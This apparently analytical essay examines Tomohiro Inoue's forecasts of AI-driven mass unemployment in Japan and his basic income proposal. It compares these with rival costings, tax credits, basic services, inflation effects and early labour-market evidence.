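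The job guarantee has one advantage over Inoue's scheme in that it adjusts by itself, whereas someone has to decide how much variable basic income to pay. When private firms start hiring, people leave the public jobs and government spending falls.

### What ¥70,000 a month would cost

In 2018 Inoue proposed a basic income of ¥70,000 a month for every person, or ¥840,000 a year, and he expected the amount to grow as AI advanced. He estimated the total cost at about ¥100 trillion a year. After cuts to child allowances, employment insurance and other programmes, the government would still need about ¥64 trillion in new revenue. He said adding 25 percentage points to income tax would raise that amount.

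The average taxpayer gets much of this money back. A single person breaks even at an income of ¥3.36 million a year, where the 25% tax equals the ¥840,000 payment. A couple with two children receive four payments, so they break even at ¥13.44 million.

| Household income | Extra tax | Single person's net gain | Family of four's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¥0 | ¥0 | +¥840,000 | +¥3,360,000 |
| ¥2 million | ¥500,000 | +¥340,000 | +¥2,860,000 |
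| ¥3.36 million | ¥840,000 | ¥0 | +¥2,520,000 |
| ¥6 million | ¥1,500,000 | −¥660,000 | +¥1,860,000 |
| ¥13.44 million | ¥3,360,000 | −¥2,520,000 | ¥0 |

Inoue said that the real question about funding was whether the rich could bear the burden and would agree to bear it. That is roughly right for families, but a single person earning ¥4 million a year is hardly rich and would still lose ¥160,000 a year.

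The table also leaves out the benefits that people would lose. Inoue's figures imply cuts of about ¥36 trillion, and child allowances and employment insurance total far less than that. The economist Yutaka Harada, later a member of the Bank of Japan's policy board, had published a very similar plan in 2015. Harada's *Basic Income* presents it as a way to fight poverty when Japan has a large deficit and voters oppose both higher taxes and cuts to pensions and health care. As the Tokyo Foundation describes it, he would pay ¥70,000 a month to adults and ¥30,000 to those under 20, for ¥96.3 trillion a year. A flat 30% tax on ¥256.5 trillion of wages and self-employment income would replace the existing income tax.

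A quarter of ¥256 trillion is exactly the ¥64 trillion that Inoue wanted. Harada's cuts, in Morinobu's account, come to ¥35.8 trillion, also almost the same as Inoue's, so Inoue very probably worked from Harada's costing or from the same data. Of Harada's savings, ¥16.6 trillion comes from abolishing the basic pension. A pensioner would swap a basic pension of up to about ¥65,000 a month for ¥70,000, and would gain very little. Another ¥5 trillion comes from public works, which a basic income would not replace.

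Harada claims that the middle class would pay about as much as now. A single person earning ¥6 million now pays roughly ¥200,000 in income tax and ¥900,000 in social insurance. Under the plan he would pay ¥1.8 million in tax and receive ¥840,000, a net payment of ¥960,000. The two amounts are similar only if the new tax also replaces his social insurance contributions. Some of those contributions fund health care, which is not among the cuts that Morinobu lists.

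Morinobu's other objection is that ¥70,000 is too little. Public assistance for a single person in their fifties is about ¥130,000 a month, including ¥50,000 for housing, so abolishing it, as Harada proposes, would make the poorest people poorer. The Keio economist Atsuhiro Yamada likewise concludes in *Basic Income from the Perspective of Minimum Living Security* (2021) that a basic income can't guarantee a minimum standard of living by itself. The economist Wataru Suzuki estimates that a more generous plan, paying ¥100,000 a month to everyone aged 15 or over and ¥66,000 to younger children, would cost ¥145 trillion. Suzuki finds ¥99.4 trillion of this in existing budgets, but more than half of that comes from abolishing tax deductions, which amounts to a tax increase. Raising the remaining ¥45.5 trillion would require increasing income tax by another 23 percentage points.

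All of these plans tax wages, which is a problem for Inoue because he expects wages to disappear. If four in five jobs went and average pay stayed the same, the tax base would shrink from ¥256 trillion to about ¥51 trillion, and a 25% tax would raise only ¥13 trillion. The basic income would then have to come from profits, land and inheritances. In 2018 Inoue suggested raising inheritance tax, but the 25-point figure is for starting a basic income in today's economy and does little to show how to pay for one after AGI. Taxing profits would be even harder if foreign companies owned the AI.

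### Choosing who gets help

Japan already has public assistance for people who fall below a minimum income, but Inoue argues in a 2021 essay that it could not cope with mass unemployment. Officials have to decide who deserves help, and he thinks this process would break down if the number of people who qualified rose dramatically. A payment to everyone would not require such decisions. Existing social security also does little for the long-term unemployed, the working poor, or young people who are neither working nor studying.

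He also has a moral reason for a basic income. A 2018 article on 本がすき。 publicising his book reports that few Japanese people oppose state help for disabled or seriously ill people, but far more oppose helping the poor than in other rich countries, because they see laziness as the main cause of poverty. A basic income goes to everyone, so nobody has to prove that they aren't lazy to receive it.

The argument is good against a welfare office that examines each applicant, but much weaker against a computer that reads tax records. Inoue accepted in 2018 that Japan could use a negative income tax, which pays each person only the difference between the basic income and the extra tax. In the table above, someone earning ¥2 million would receive ¥340,000. People end up with the same amount and far less money passes through the government, but the state has to know what everyone earns.

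During the pandemic in 2020, Japan paid ¥100,000 to every resident. According to Morinobu, it was the only G7 country to make such payments without an income limit. Inoue had expected people to see the need for a basic income only around 2030, after AI had put many out of work. In 2021 he wrote that COVID-19 had caused unemployment and poverty sooner, and so had brought the debate forward by ten years. He also published 「現金給付」の経済学 ("The Economics of Cash Payments") that year.

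But the payment to everybody was not especially quick. Residents had to apply by post or online, and municipal staff checked online applications against the resident register. The United States and Britain used income data they already held to send targeted payments to many people who had never applied. The debate also moved away from Inoue. By June 2026, Eiji Hara and his co-author were proposing a refundable tax credit for people in Japan struggling with high prices, run through ordinary tax returns and employers' year-end tax adjustments, in *給付付き税額控除を核とした応急的な再分配制度改革の提案*.

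Morinobu has long supported a credit of this kind. It reduces a worker's tax bill, and if the credit exceeds the bill, the state pays the worker the difference. In the American version he describes, the credit for a couple with two children rises with their income, reaching $5,036 when they earn $12,590. It stays level until they earn $21,450, then falls, reaching zero at $45,373. The credit encourages people to take low-paid work and costs a small fraction of what a basic income would. But targeting also wastes money, since between 20% and 30% of the American payments are made through error or fraud.

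Which of the two is better depends largely on whether jobs exist. A couple who earn nothing get nothing from the American credit, so it can help a cashier whose pay has fallen but not one who has lost their job to a machine. Morinobu's proposal is probably the better use of public money if Inoue's forecast is wrong, but if the forecast is right, the credit would not help most of the people who needed it.

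### Basic services and the anti-austerity movement

The Keio economist Eisaku Ide would rather provide services than cash. In *"Basic Income" and "Basic Services"* (2021), he notes that the one-off ¥100,000 payment cost ¥13 trillion, and estimates that the same sum each year would make university, nursing care and disability services free, and cut patients' share of medical bills from 30% to 20%. It would also pay ¥20,000 a month towards housing for the poorest fifth of households, and ¥50,000 a month to the unemployed. A six-percentage-point rise in consumption tax would cover the cost. Services cost less than cash because only those who need them use them, even when they are free.

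Ide's comparison of ¥13 trillion with the ¥100 trillion for a basic income isn't quite fair, because most people would get the tax they paid back as income, while the hours a nurse spends on a patient can't be used again. But he is right that people's needs differ. A single mother and her child would get ¥200,000 a year between them from a ¥13 trillion payment, and would need 20 years to save the ¥4 million that a degree costs.

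Ide also rejects Inoue's starting point, the argument from AI, as outdated. He thinks total employment will hold up because people will move to advanced tasks that machines can't do, and his costing relies on that. Paying ¥50,000 a month to 3.5 million unemployed people, the peak he mentions from the 2008 financial crisis, would cost ¥2.1 trillion a year. With 50 million out of work, as in Inoue's forecast, it would cost ¥30 trillion a year, and the scheme would be close to a basic income.

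Tadasu Matsuo, an economist at Ritsumeikan University interviewed by the web magazine HOUYHNHNM in 2020, belongs to another camp close to Inoue's, the anti-austerity movement. Like Inoue, he thinks that Japan stagnated because too little money was circulating, and that the government should borrow more and spend it on people. He wanted no consumption tax, free hospitals and education, and generous pensions. Inoue aligns himself with the movement in the subtitle of his 2021 book, which says that anti-austerity will revive Japan. But Matsuo also wants everyone to have a secure, full-time job, while Inoue expects most people to live without one.

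### Whether people would stop working

The Tokyo Foundation's 2020 article says that European and American experiments "paint a discouraging picture" of the effect on work. Morinobu's description of the Finnish trial is milder. In 2017 and 2018, Finland gave €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people and compared them with 173,000 others. Recipients kept the money if they found a job. Over twelve months, they worked an average of six days more than the comparison group and reported being happier and more confident. But everyone in the trial was unemployed at the start, and nobody paid higher taxes to fund it, so it does not show how a worker earning ¥4 million would respond to a basic income that came with a tax increase of 25 percentage points.

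Inoue argued in a 2018 lecture that people in such experiments had hardly lost their will to work, and that those who worked less did so for good reasons, such as going back to school or taking longer parental leave. He also cited Iran, which he said paid every citizen about ¥1.8 million a year. That figure is more than thirty times too high, and would have been roughly three times the country's output per person. Iran began its payments at the end of 2010 to compensate people for cuts in energy subsidies, and gave each person about $45 a month, or around ¥50,000 a year.

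The mistake probably comes from a comparison with American incomes. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei, who studied the programme, valued the payments at about 29% of median household income. The same share of the median American household's income in 2015 was about $16,400, or ¥1.8 million at 2018 exchange rates. Inoue's conclusion still holds, because the two economists found no general fall in working hours or in the number of people working, even though the payments were large by Iranian standards. But Iran left the amount unchanged while prices rose severalfold, so the payments lost most of their value over the decade.

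### After deflation

Inoue developed his monetary argument when prices in Japan were hardly rising. BNP Paribas (2023) noted that Japanese inflation had since climbed to 3–4%. In the 2020 interview, Matsuo expected the pandemic to bring deflation and a stronger yen, which would make imports cheaper. Instead, the yen fell sharply in 2022, while the war in Ukraine was raising world energy and food prices.

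Much of this inflation came from abroad, so we can't conclude that cash payments caused it. The American experience is more awkward for Inoue, because the economist Nobuhiro Kiyotaki, in the Japan Economic Foundation's *Modern Economics Provides Solutions for Macroeconomic Stability*, names the size of the last US pandemic package as one cause of inflation there. The United States gave people a lot of money when its economy could not produce much more, which is the opposite of the situation Inoue has in mind for AGI.

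The variable tier handles imported inflation badly. Cutting the payment when households spend too much reduces demand, as intended. But when oil gets more expensive, the same rule takes money from people whose heating bills have just gone up, and it does little about the price of oil. The authorities would have to judge which kind of inflation they faced, so the payment would no longer follow a simple rule. The fixed tier also loses value with inflation unless the government raises it. After four years of 3% inflation, ¥70,000 buys what about ¥62,000 used to.

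Higher interest rates do more damage, because they make creating money expensive. New money ends up in commercial banks' accounts at the central bank, which has to pay interest on those accounts to keep market rates above zero. If Japan created ¥10 trillion a year for a decade, a 1% rate would cost the central bank ¥1 trillion a year from then on. Morinobu cites a finance ministry estimate that a one-point rise in rates adds ¥3.6 trillion to the annual cost of government debt by the third year. Inoue's reassurance in 2018 that the Bank of Japan was buying up the debt is much less convincing now that rates are above zero.

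Ide returned to the subject in *新時代における財政のパラダイムシフト*, written when the government was planning an income tax cut for June 2024. He thought it strange to hand out cash and cut taxes while prices were rising, and quoted the British prime minister James Callaghan, who told his party in 1976 that a country could no longer spend its way out of a recession. In his 2026 slides, Inoue still gives ¥70,000 as an example of a monthly basic income and still warns of a shortage of demand, but he doesn't discuss the inflation of the years in between.

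Inoue's long-term argument can still hold despite that inflation, because it concerns an economy where machines produce far more than people can afford to buy. But the case for creating money now depended on zero interest rates and idle capacity. Under Inoue's own rule, inflation of 3–4% would be a reason to shrink or stop the variable payment.

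## After ChatGPT: new dates, remaining jobs and the evidence so far

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the year Japanese prices began to climb, and it helped Inoue's argument much more than inflation did. His argument had always depended on machines becoming general, and ChatGPT was a single program that could write, translate, summarise and code. A year later he published AI失業 ("AI Unemployment"), which the Cabinet Office lists among its references on AI and work. He set out a revised forecast in a 2025 article, and again on 15 April 2026, when he spoke online to a study group at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. According to the ministry's minutes, this was the second meeting of the group, which studies how people and digital technology should relate in future society.

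### A narrower AGI

In 2018 Inoue thought AGI might run robots that could do all the housework or all the work of a carer. His 2025 article drops physical work from the definition and defines AGI as an AI that can do most tasks possible on a computer at least as well as the average specialist in each task. He calls a machine that can paint a wall or water a plant a "general-purpose robot" instead. His 2026 slides define AGI as an AI that can do most of the work an average worker can do on a PC.

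The 2026 standard is lower, because it requires AGI to match an average worker, who can't draft a merger contract, while the 2025 standard required it to match the lawyers who do. Even so, the date moved later. In 2025 Inoue thought nobody could rule out AGI in 2027, while the slides put it around 2030, with a question mark. The change is smaller than it looks, because 2027 came from forecasts by former OpenAI researchers, and the same article describes a path to AGI by 2030 and robots some time in the 2030s. He told the April meeting that AGI was a few years away.

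Inoue has kept the 2030 date he gave in 2016, but he now forecasts a much smaller advance and expects it to come from language models instead of imitated brain modules. An AI that handled most office work by 2030 would fulfil the new forecast but only part of the old one. His growth theory depends on the rest of the old forecast, because an economy without human labour also needs machines that can build, cook and carry.

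### Office work first

Inoue expects office jobs to go before manual ones because AGI should spread faster than robots, partly because of robots' cost and limited dexterity. Robots still struggle to grip a tomato or fold a shirt, and in his slides he gives five reasons why a robot hairdresser is hard to build. Heads differ in shape, cuts must be accurate to a millimetre, nobody can undo a bad cut, a good haircut is hard to define, and the machine might injure the customer.

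In 2025 Inoue considered cost a bigger obstacle than technical difficulty. But his slides list Tesla's Optimus robot at $20,000 to $30,000, roughly a year's average pay in Japan. A robot that could replace a worker at that price would quickly pay for itself, so the problems in the hairdresser example probably explain the delay better.

The delay lets office workers move into manual jobs, at least for a while. Inoue reports about 0.32 openings per applicant for general clerical work in Japan and about five in construction. He welcomes a large shift from office to manual work. He writes that some of his students would enjoy restaurant work more but feel they must take an office job because of their parents, appearances or the pay. He wants policies that raise the wages and status of manual work. Such work is a good choice for a 22-year-old who dislikes office work, but on Inoue's timeline a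 clerk who retrains at 40 might have to change occupations again before 50.

### Directors and ghost workers

Copying a song or an app costs almost nothing, but somebody has to pay to make the first one. Inoue argues that generative AI cuts that fixed cost to almost nothing too, and calls the result an "idea-to-product" economy (アイディア即プロダクト). He says a person who has never programmed can now develop a phone app in under three days, when a skilled engineer used to need three months. The metaverse, the subject of his earlier book メタバースと経済の未来 ("The Metaverse and the Future of the Economy"), is an extreme case, since nearly everything for sale in a virtual world is a digital good.

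People in this economy mostly do "direction work", which means deciding what to make, instructing the AI and checking the result. Others do "ghost work", the hidden labour that keeps AI running, such as sorting violent images from harmless ones. They often do it as one-off jobs through sites like Amazon Mechanical Turk. The slides quote Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, who wrote a book on ghost work, as forecasting that 60% of today's jobs worldwide will probably become some form of it by 2055.

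The 2025 article predicts that direction work will grow explosively, while the 2026 slides cast doubt on whether more than a handful of people could live on it. Inoue's example of an animated film shows how both could be right. A director and 50 illustrators used to need a year to make one, or about 600 months of work in total, and he expects a director alone to finish in little more than a month. To keep all 51 people employed as directors, audiences would have to watch about 600 times as many films, which they don't have time to do. Many more people could therefore direct films even if few make a living from it.

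He had anticipated this problem in the 2018 lecture. He said that in most occupations many people earn around the average, but in creative work the largest group earns the least, so a nation of artists would be a disaster for incomes. At the April meeting he predicted an extremely unequal society in which a few "super workers" earn a great deal, ghost workers have unstable incomes and many people find hardly any work.

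The slides also cite a 2023 experiment by Daniel Schwarcz and Jonathan Choi, in which AI helped the weakest performers most at legal analysis. Inoue suggests that skill may lose its market value, whereas economists often treat this kind of result as good news for equality. Oyama, a member of the study group, asked whether people who had never made anything could direct AI at all, or whether the AI would really be steering them. Inoue answered that skills and knowledge would lose their value on the labour market but that good directors would still need them, along with hands-on experience. He concedes a lot here, because if the market pays for good direction, which takes skill, it still pays for skill. His answer also leaves open how directors would be trained, since people have usually learned their trade in the junior jobs that AI can do first.

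### The back-scratcher

Inoue expects three kinds of work to remain: creativity, management and hospitality (CMH). Creativity includes novels, films, research and product planning, management includes running companies and factories, and hospitality includes nursing, hotel work and massage. In his slides, he predicts that only a small minority of people will do such work in 2050.

His explanation is that AI has no experience, will or values of its own, because it has no human body and is not a copy of a whole brain. It can imitate all three if it has data, but it can't judge something really new, because the data contain only tastes that people have already expressed. An AI trained only on paintings made before Impressionism would have no record of anyone liking the style, but a person could look at a Monet and find out whether they liked it.

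Inoue's everyday example is the back-scratcher. Somebody has an itch they can't reach, finds this unpleasant and decides to make a tool. They try a prototype and improve it when it doesn't quite relieve the itch. An AI could design the tool, but people would have to tell it about the itch, and it couldn't feel whether the tool worked.

This is a good argument that AI needs information from people, but a much weaker one that it needs employees. Although human taste would remain essential, few people would be paid for it. People describe their itches online without being paid. A company could have an AI design a hundred back-scratchers, send them to customers and ask which they liked. It could also discover a new style of painting by showing people thousands of pictures and recording which ones they look at longest.

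Research is the part of CMH that has fared worst. In 2018 Inoue expected jobs that require thinking and understanding to stay with people, because AI found abstract concepts difficult. In September 2026 about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours ("Why would you ruin your career?", Live Science, September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Two months later, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the amount of computation grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier, "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2", November 2026). This result counts more against Inoue's prediction, because many experts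 had expected the answer to be 2, so the AI can't have reached 9/4 by imitating their opinions.

Inoue could reply that people had posed both problems, and that a computer can check a proof without knowing what anybody enjoys, whereas no such check exists for a back-scratcher. He told the April meeting that people would still ask the first question, and the mathematical results don't contradict this narrower claim. But it leaves work for far fewer researchers than his list of remaining jobs implies, and his slides also forecast a "crisis of scientists" before the one for manual workers. The claim may also eventually fail. According to the ministry's June 2026 summary, Youichiro Miyake of the University of Tokyo told the group's next meeting that today's AI solves problems inside a frame people give it, but that future AI will set its own.

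### Superintelligence and important decisions

Inoue published a book on superintelligence, 人工超知能, in 2017. Its subtitle, roughly "What Lies Between Life and Machines", recalls the "wall of life" he had described the year before. His 2026 timeline places superintelligence after AI scientists. He argues that some jobs will remain as long as AI might run out of control, because people will have to keep the important decisions. He therefore sees a contradiction between two common claims about highly advanced AI, that it might run out of control and destroy humanity and that it will eliminate all human work.

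The trouble is in "have to". That people ought to keep control doesn't mean that they will, and the two claims are perfectly compatible if people are careless. A company might hand over its decisions because its competitors already have, even if every manager involved thinks this unwise. (If AI did destroy humanity, all the jobs would go too.)

Noriyuki Yanagawa, an economist at the University of Tokyo, argued in the 2026 lecture *AI は『労働者親和型』に* that society does not permit everything that is technically possible, and gave weapons and genetic engineering as examples. Those are easier to restrict than the use of AI to make decisions, because a government can ban a weapon outright. People can hand decisions over to AI gradually while still formally approving them.

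An experiment with 453 professionals suggests how. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of MIT gave them realistic writing tasks and let a random half use ChatGPT. Hiroaki Miyamoto (2026), a labour economist at Hitotsubashi University, recounts in *AI が進展すると人は仕事を失うのか* that the ChatGPT group took about 40% less time and produced work of about 18% higher quality. Many submitted the AI's text almost unchanged, although the final decision was theirs, and those who edited it typically spent only a few minutes. The tasks were ordinary business writing, and people may well be more careful when a mistake could be disastrous.

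Leaving every important decision to people would not save many jobs. Inoue's slides divide hiring into eight steps, from writing the advertisement to sending the offer, and leave people mainly to give instructions, check and decide. Suppose that a hire takes 20 hours of staff time today and the decision takes one of them. If the same proportion held everywhere, the work of the 63 million people employed in Japan in 2016 would shrink to the equivalent of about three million full-time jobs, well short of the 13 million implied by Inoue's one-in-ten figure.

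The rest would have to come from work that people prefer humans to do. The economist Anton Korinek calls these "nostalgic jobs", and Miyamoto's examples are judges, police officers, clergy and teachers. This preference is a firmer basis for Inoue's hospitality category than the risk of disaster, because it can last even if AI becomes completely safe.

### Does higher productivity mean fewer jobs?

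Many economists say that AI will raise productivity instead of causing unemployment. Inoue replies that these are two aspects of the same change, because a company needs less labour for the same output whether AI helps a worker or replaces one. A self-checkout replaces a cashier, while an AI that makes slides seems only to help the person using it. But if a company employed somebody just to make slides, the same AI would replace that person.

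Whether employment falls depends, as it did in farming, on how strongly sales respond to price, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units that sell for ¥100 each, and wages are the only cost. AI then doubles each worker's output, and competition halves the price. With elasticity ε, sales rise to 100 × 2^ε units, and the industry needs half that many workers.

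| Elasticity | Units sold | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 |

Inoue expects luxuries to behave like the bottom row and necessities like the top row. The break-even point is higher if wages are only part of the cost. If wages are half the cost, halving the labour per unit lowers the price only to ¥75, but sales still have to double, which takes an elasticity of about 2.4.

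However, the table describes only one industry. In the top row, customers' spending falls from ¥10,000 to about ¥7,100, which leaves them ¥2,900 for other things. If they spend it on goods made entirely by people at the same wage of ¥100, that money employs 29 workers, the same number who lost their jobs. Low elasticity therefore explains why workers have to move to other industries, but mass unemployment still depends on Inoue's older argument that AGI will take the new jobs before these workers can. A shortage of demand could also cause mass unemployment if customers saved the money.

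His slides illustrate technological unemployment with bank tellers who lose their jobs to cash machines. But the engineer Osonoi (2026), in *AIで仕事はなくなるのか？*, cites James Bessen's finding that the number of American tellers rose from about 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more time advising customers. In the 2010s customers began to bank on their phones, which made branches less necessary, and the number of tellers fell. The early history of a technology may therefore be a poor guide to what comes next.

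### The labour market so far

The best evidence against a large early effect comes from Denmark. Daiji Kawaguchi, an economist at RIETI, describes it in *AI and Employment* (2025). Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations whether they used generative AI in their jobs, and linked the answers to administrative records on each person. They compared how earnings and hours changed for users and non-users in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT's release, and found no effect. Their estimates rule out average changes of more than about 2%.

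The study is less reassuring about new workers, because comparing employees may not reveal that a firm has kept its staff but stopped recruiting. American payroll records point to this kind of change. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak by July 2025, although higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom probably explain some of the fall.

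In another American study, Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found that employment and wages had risen overall in the industries and states most exposed to generative AI. Kawaguchi reports that, within that average, both fell where AI could do tasks without human help and rose where it needed a person. AI agents are designed to need less help, so employment and wages could fall overall as agents spread. Toyo Keizai Online (2026) introduces its series *AI大失業が来る* ("Mass AI Unemployment Is Coming") by stating that job losses from agents have begun in earnest in the United States. Most of the careful studies predate those agents.

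Japanese evidence so far is mostly about productivity. Miyamoto describes a study of Tokyo taxis in which an AI system suggested where drivers would find passengers. It cut the time they spent driving empty by about 7% and raised inexperienced drivers' takings by 14%, but its benefit to experienced drivers was limited. He also reports that a customer-support assistant raised the number of cases handled per hour by about 15%. If customers make no more enquiries, a call centre with that assistant needs about 13% fewer working hours, which is Inoue's point about productivity.

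For Japan's total employment, there are only projections. Takuya Hoshino (2026) of the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute scored how easily AI could replace each occupation in *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか*. Without much AI, he expects the shrinking population to leave Japan short of about 15.7 million workers by 2050. If software AI spreads, he projects 8.2 million too many workers in some occupations, mostly clerical, and 5.5 million too few in others, such as care and construction. If robots spread as well, he projects an overall surplus of about 13.4 million workers. AI and robots would then do the work of about 29 million people, and the falling population would offset more than half of that. Inoue's forecast that one person in ten will be working implies a loss of 50 million jobs.

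Scores of this kind measure only what machines could do, a weakness they share with Frey and Osborne's. In *ＡＩの雇用への影響*, Shimbun Akahata (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, makes the same criticism of an economy ministry estimate that Japan will have 4.37 million surplus clerical workers by 2040.

The slow change so far may not continue. In a model by Miyamoto and Noritaka Kudoh, employment changes gradually as long as the ease with which firms can switch from people to machines stays below a threshold. Above it, job losses and wage cuts spread suddenly. They see signs in recent American data that the threshold is falling. Miyamoto adds that Japan is badly placed for a sudden change because people who lose a job there find it relatively hard to get another.

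### The 2018 predictions

In 2018, Inoue reported a forecast that AI would understand the meaning of language around 2025, and in practice it was right. By April 2025, an AI had scored above the pass mark for the University of Tokyo's medical track, often considered the hardest entrance exam in Japan. Inoue's own prediction in 2018 that abstract thinking would remain unique to people was wrong.

Inoue was right that shortages and surpluses of labour would coexist throughout the 2020s, as the figures for clerks and builders show. He also expected banks to need visibly fewer people. The number of American bank tellers has fallen, but mobile banking started that decline before generative AI existed. He did not expect fully self-driving trucks until about 2030, so that forecast isn't due yet, though driverless taxis already operate in San Francisco and Beijing.

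Creative workers are the biggest surprise. In 2018 Inoue thought they were among the safest, but in his 2026 slides their crisis comes first. He says illustrators in China who used to draw for video games now touch up AI-generated pictures for much less money.

Inoue said AI could show up in national productivity statistics as early as 2025, but more likely in 2030. Kawaguchi concluded in October 2025 that research on wages had still produced no definite findings.
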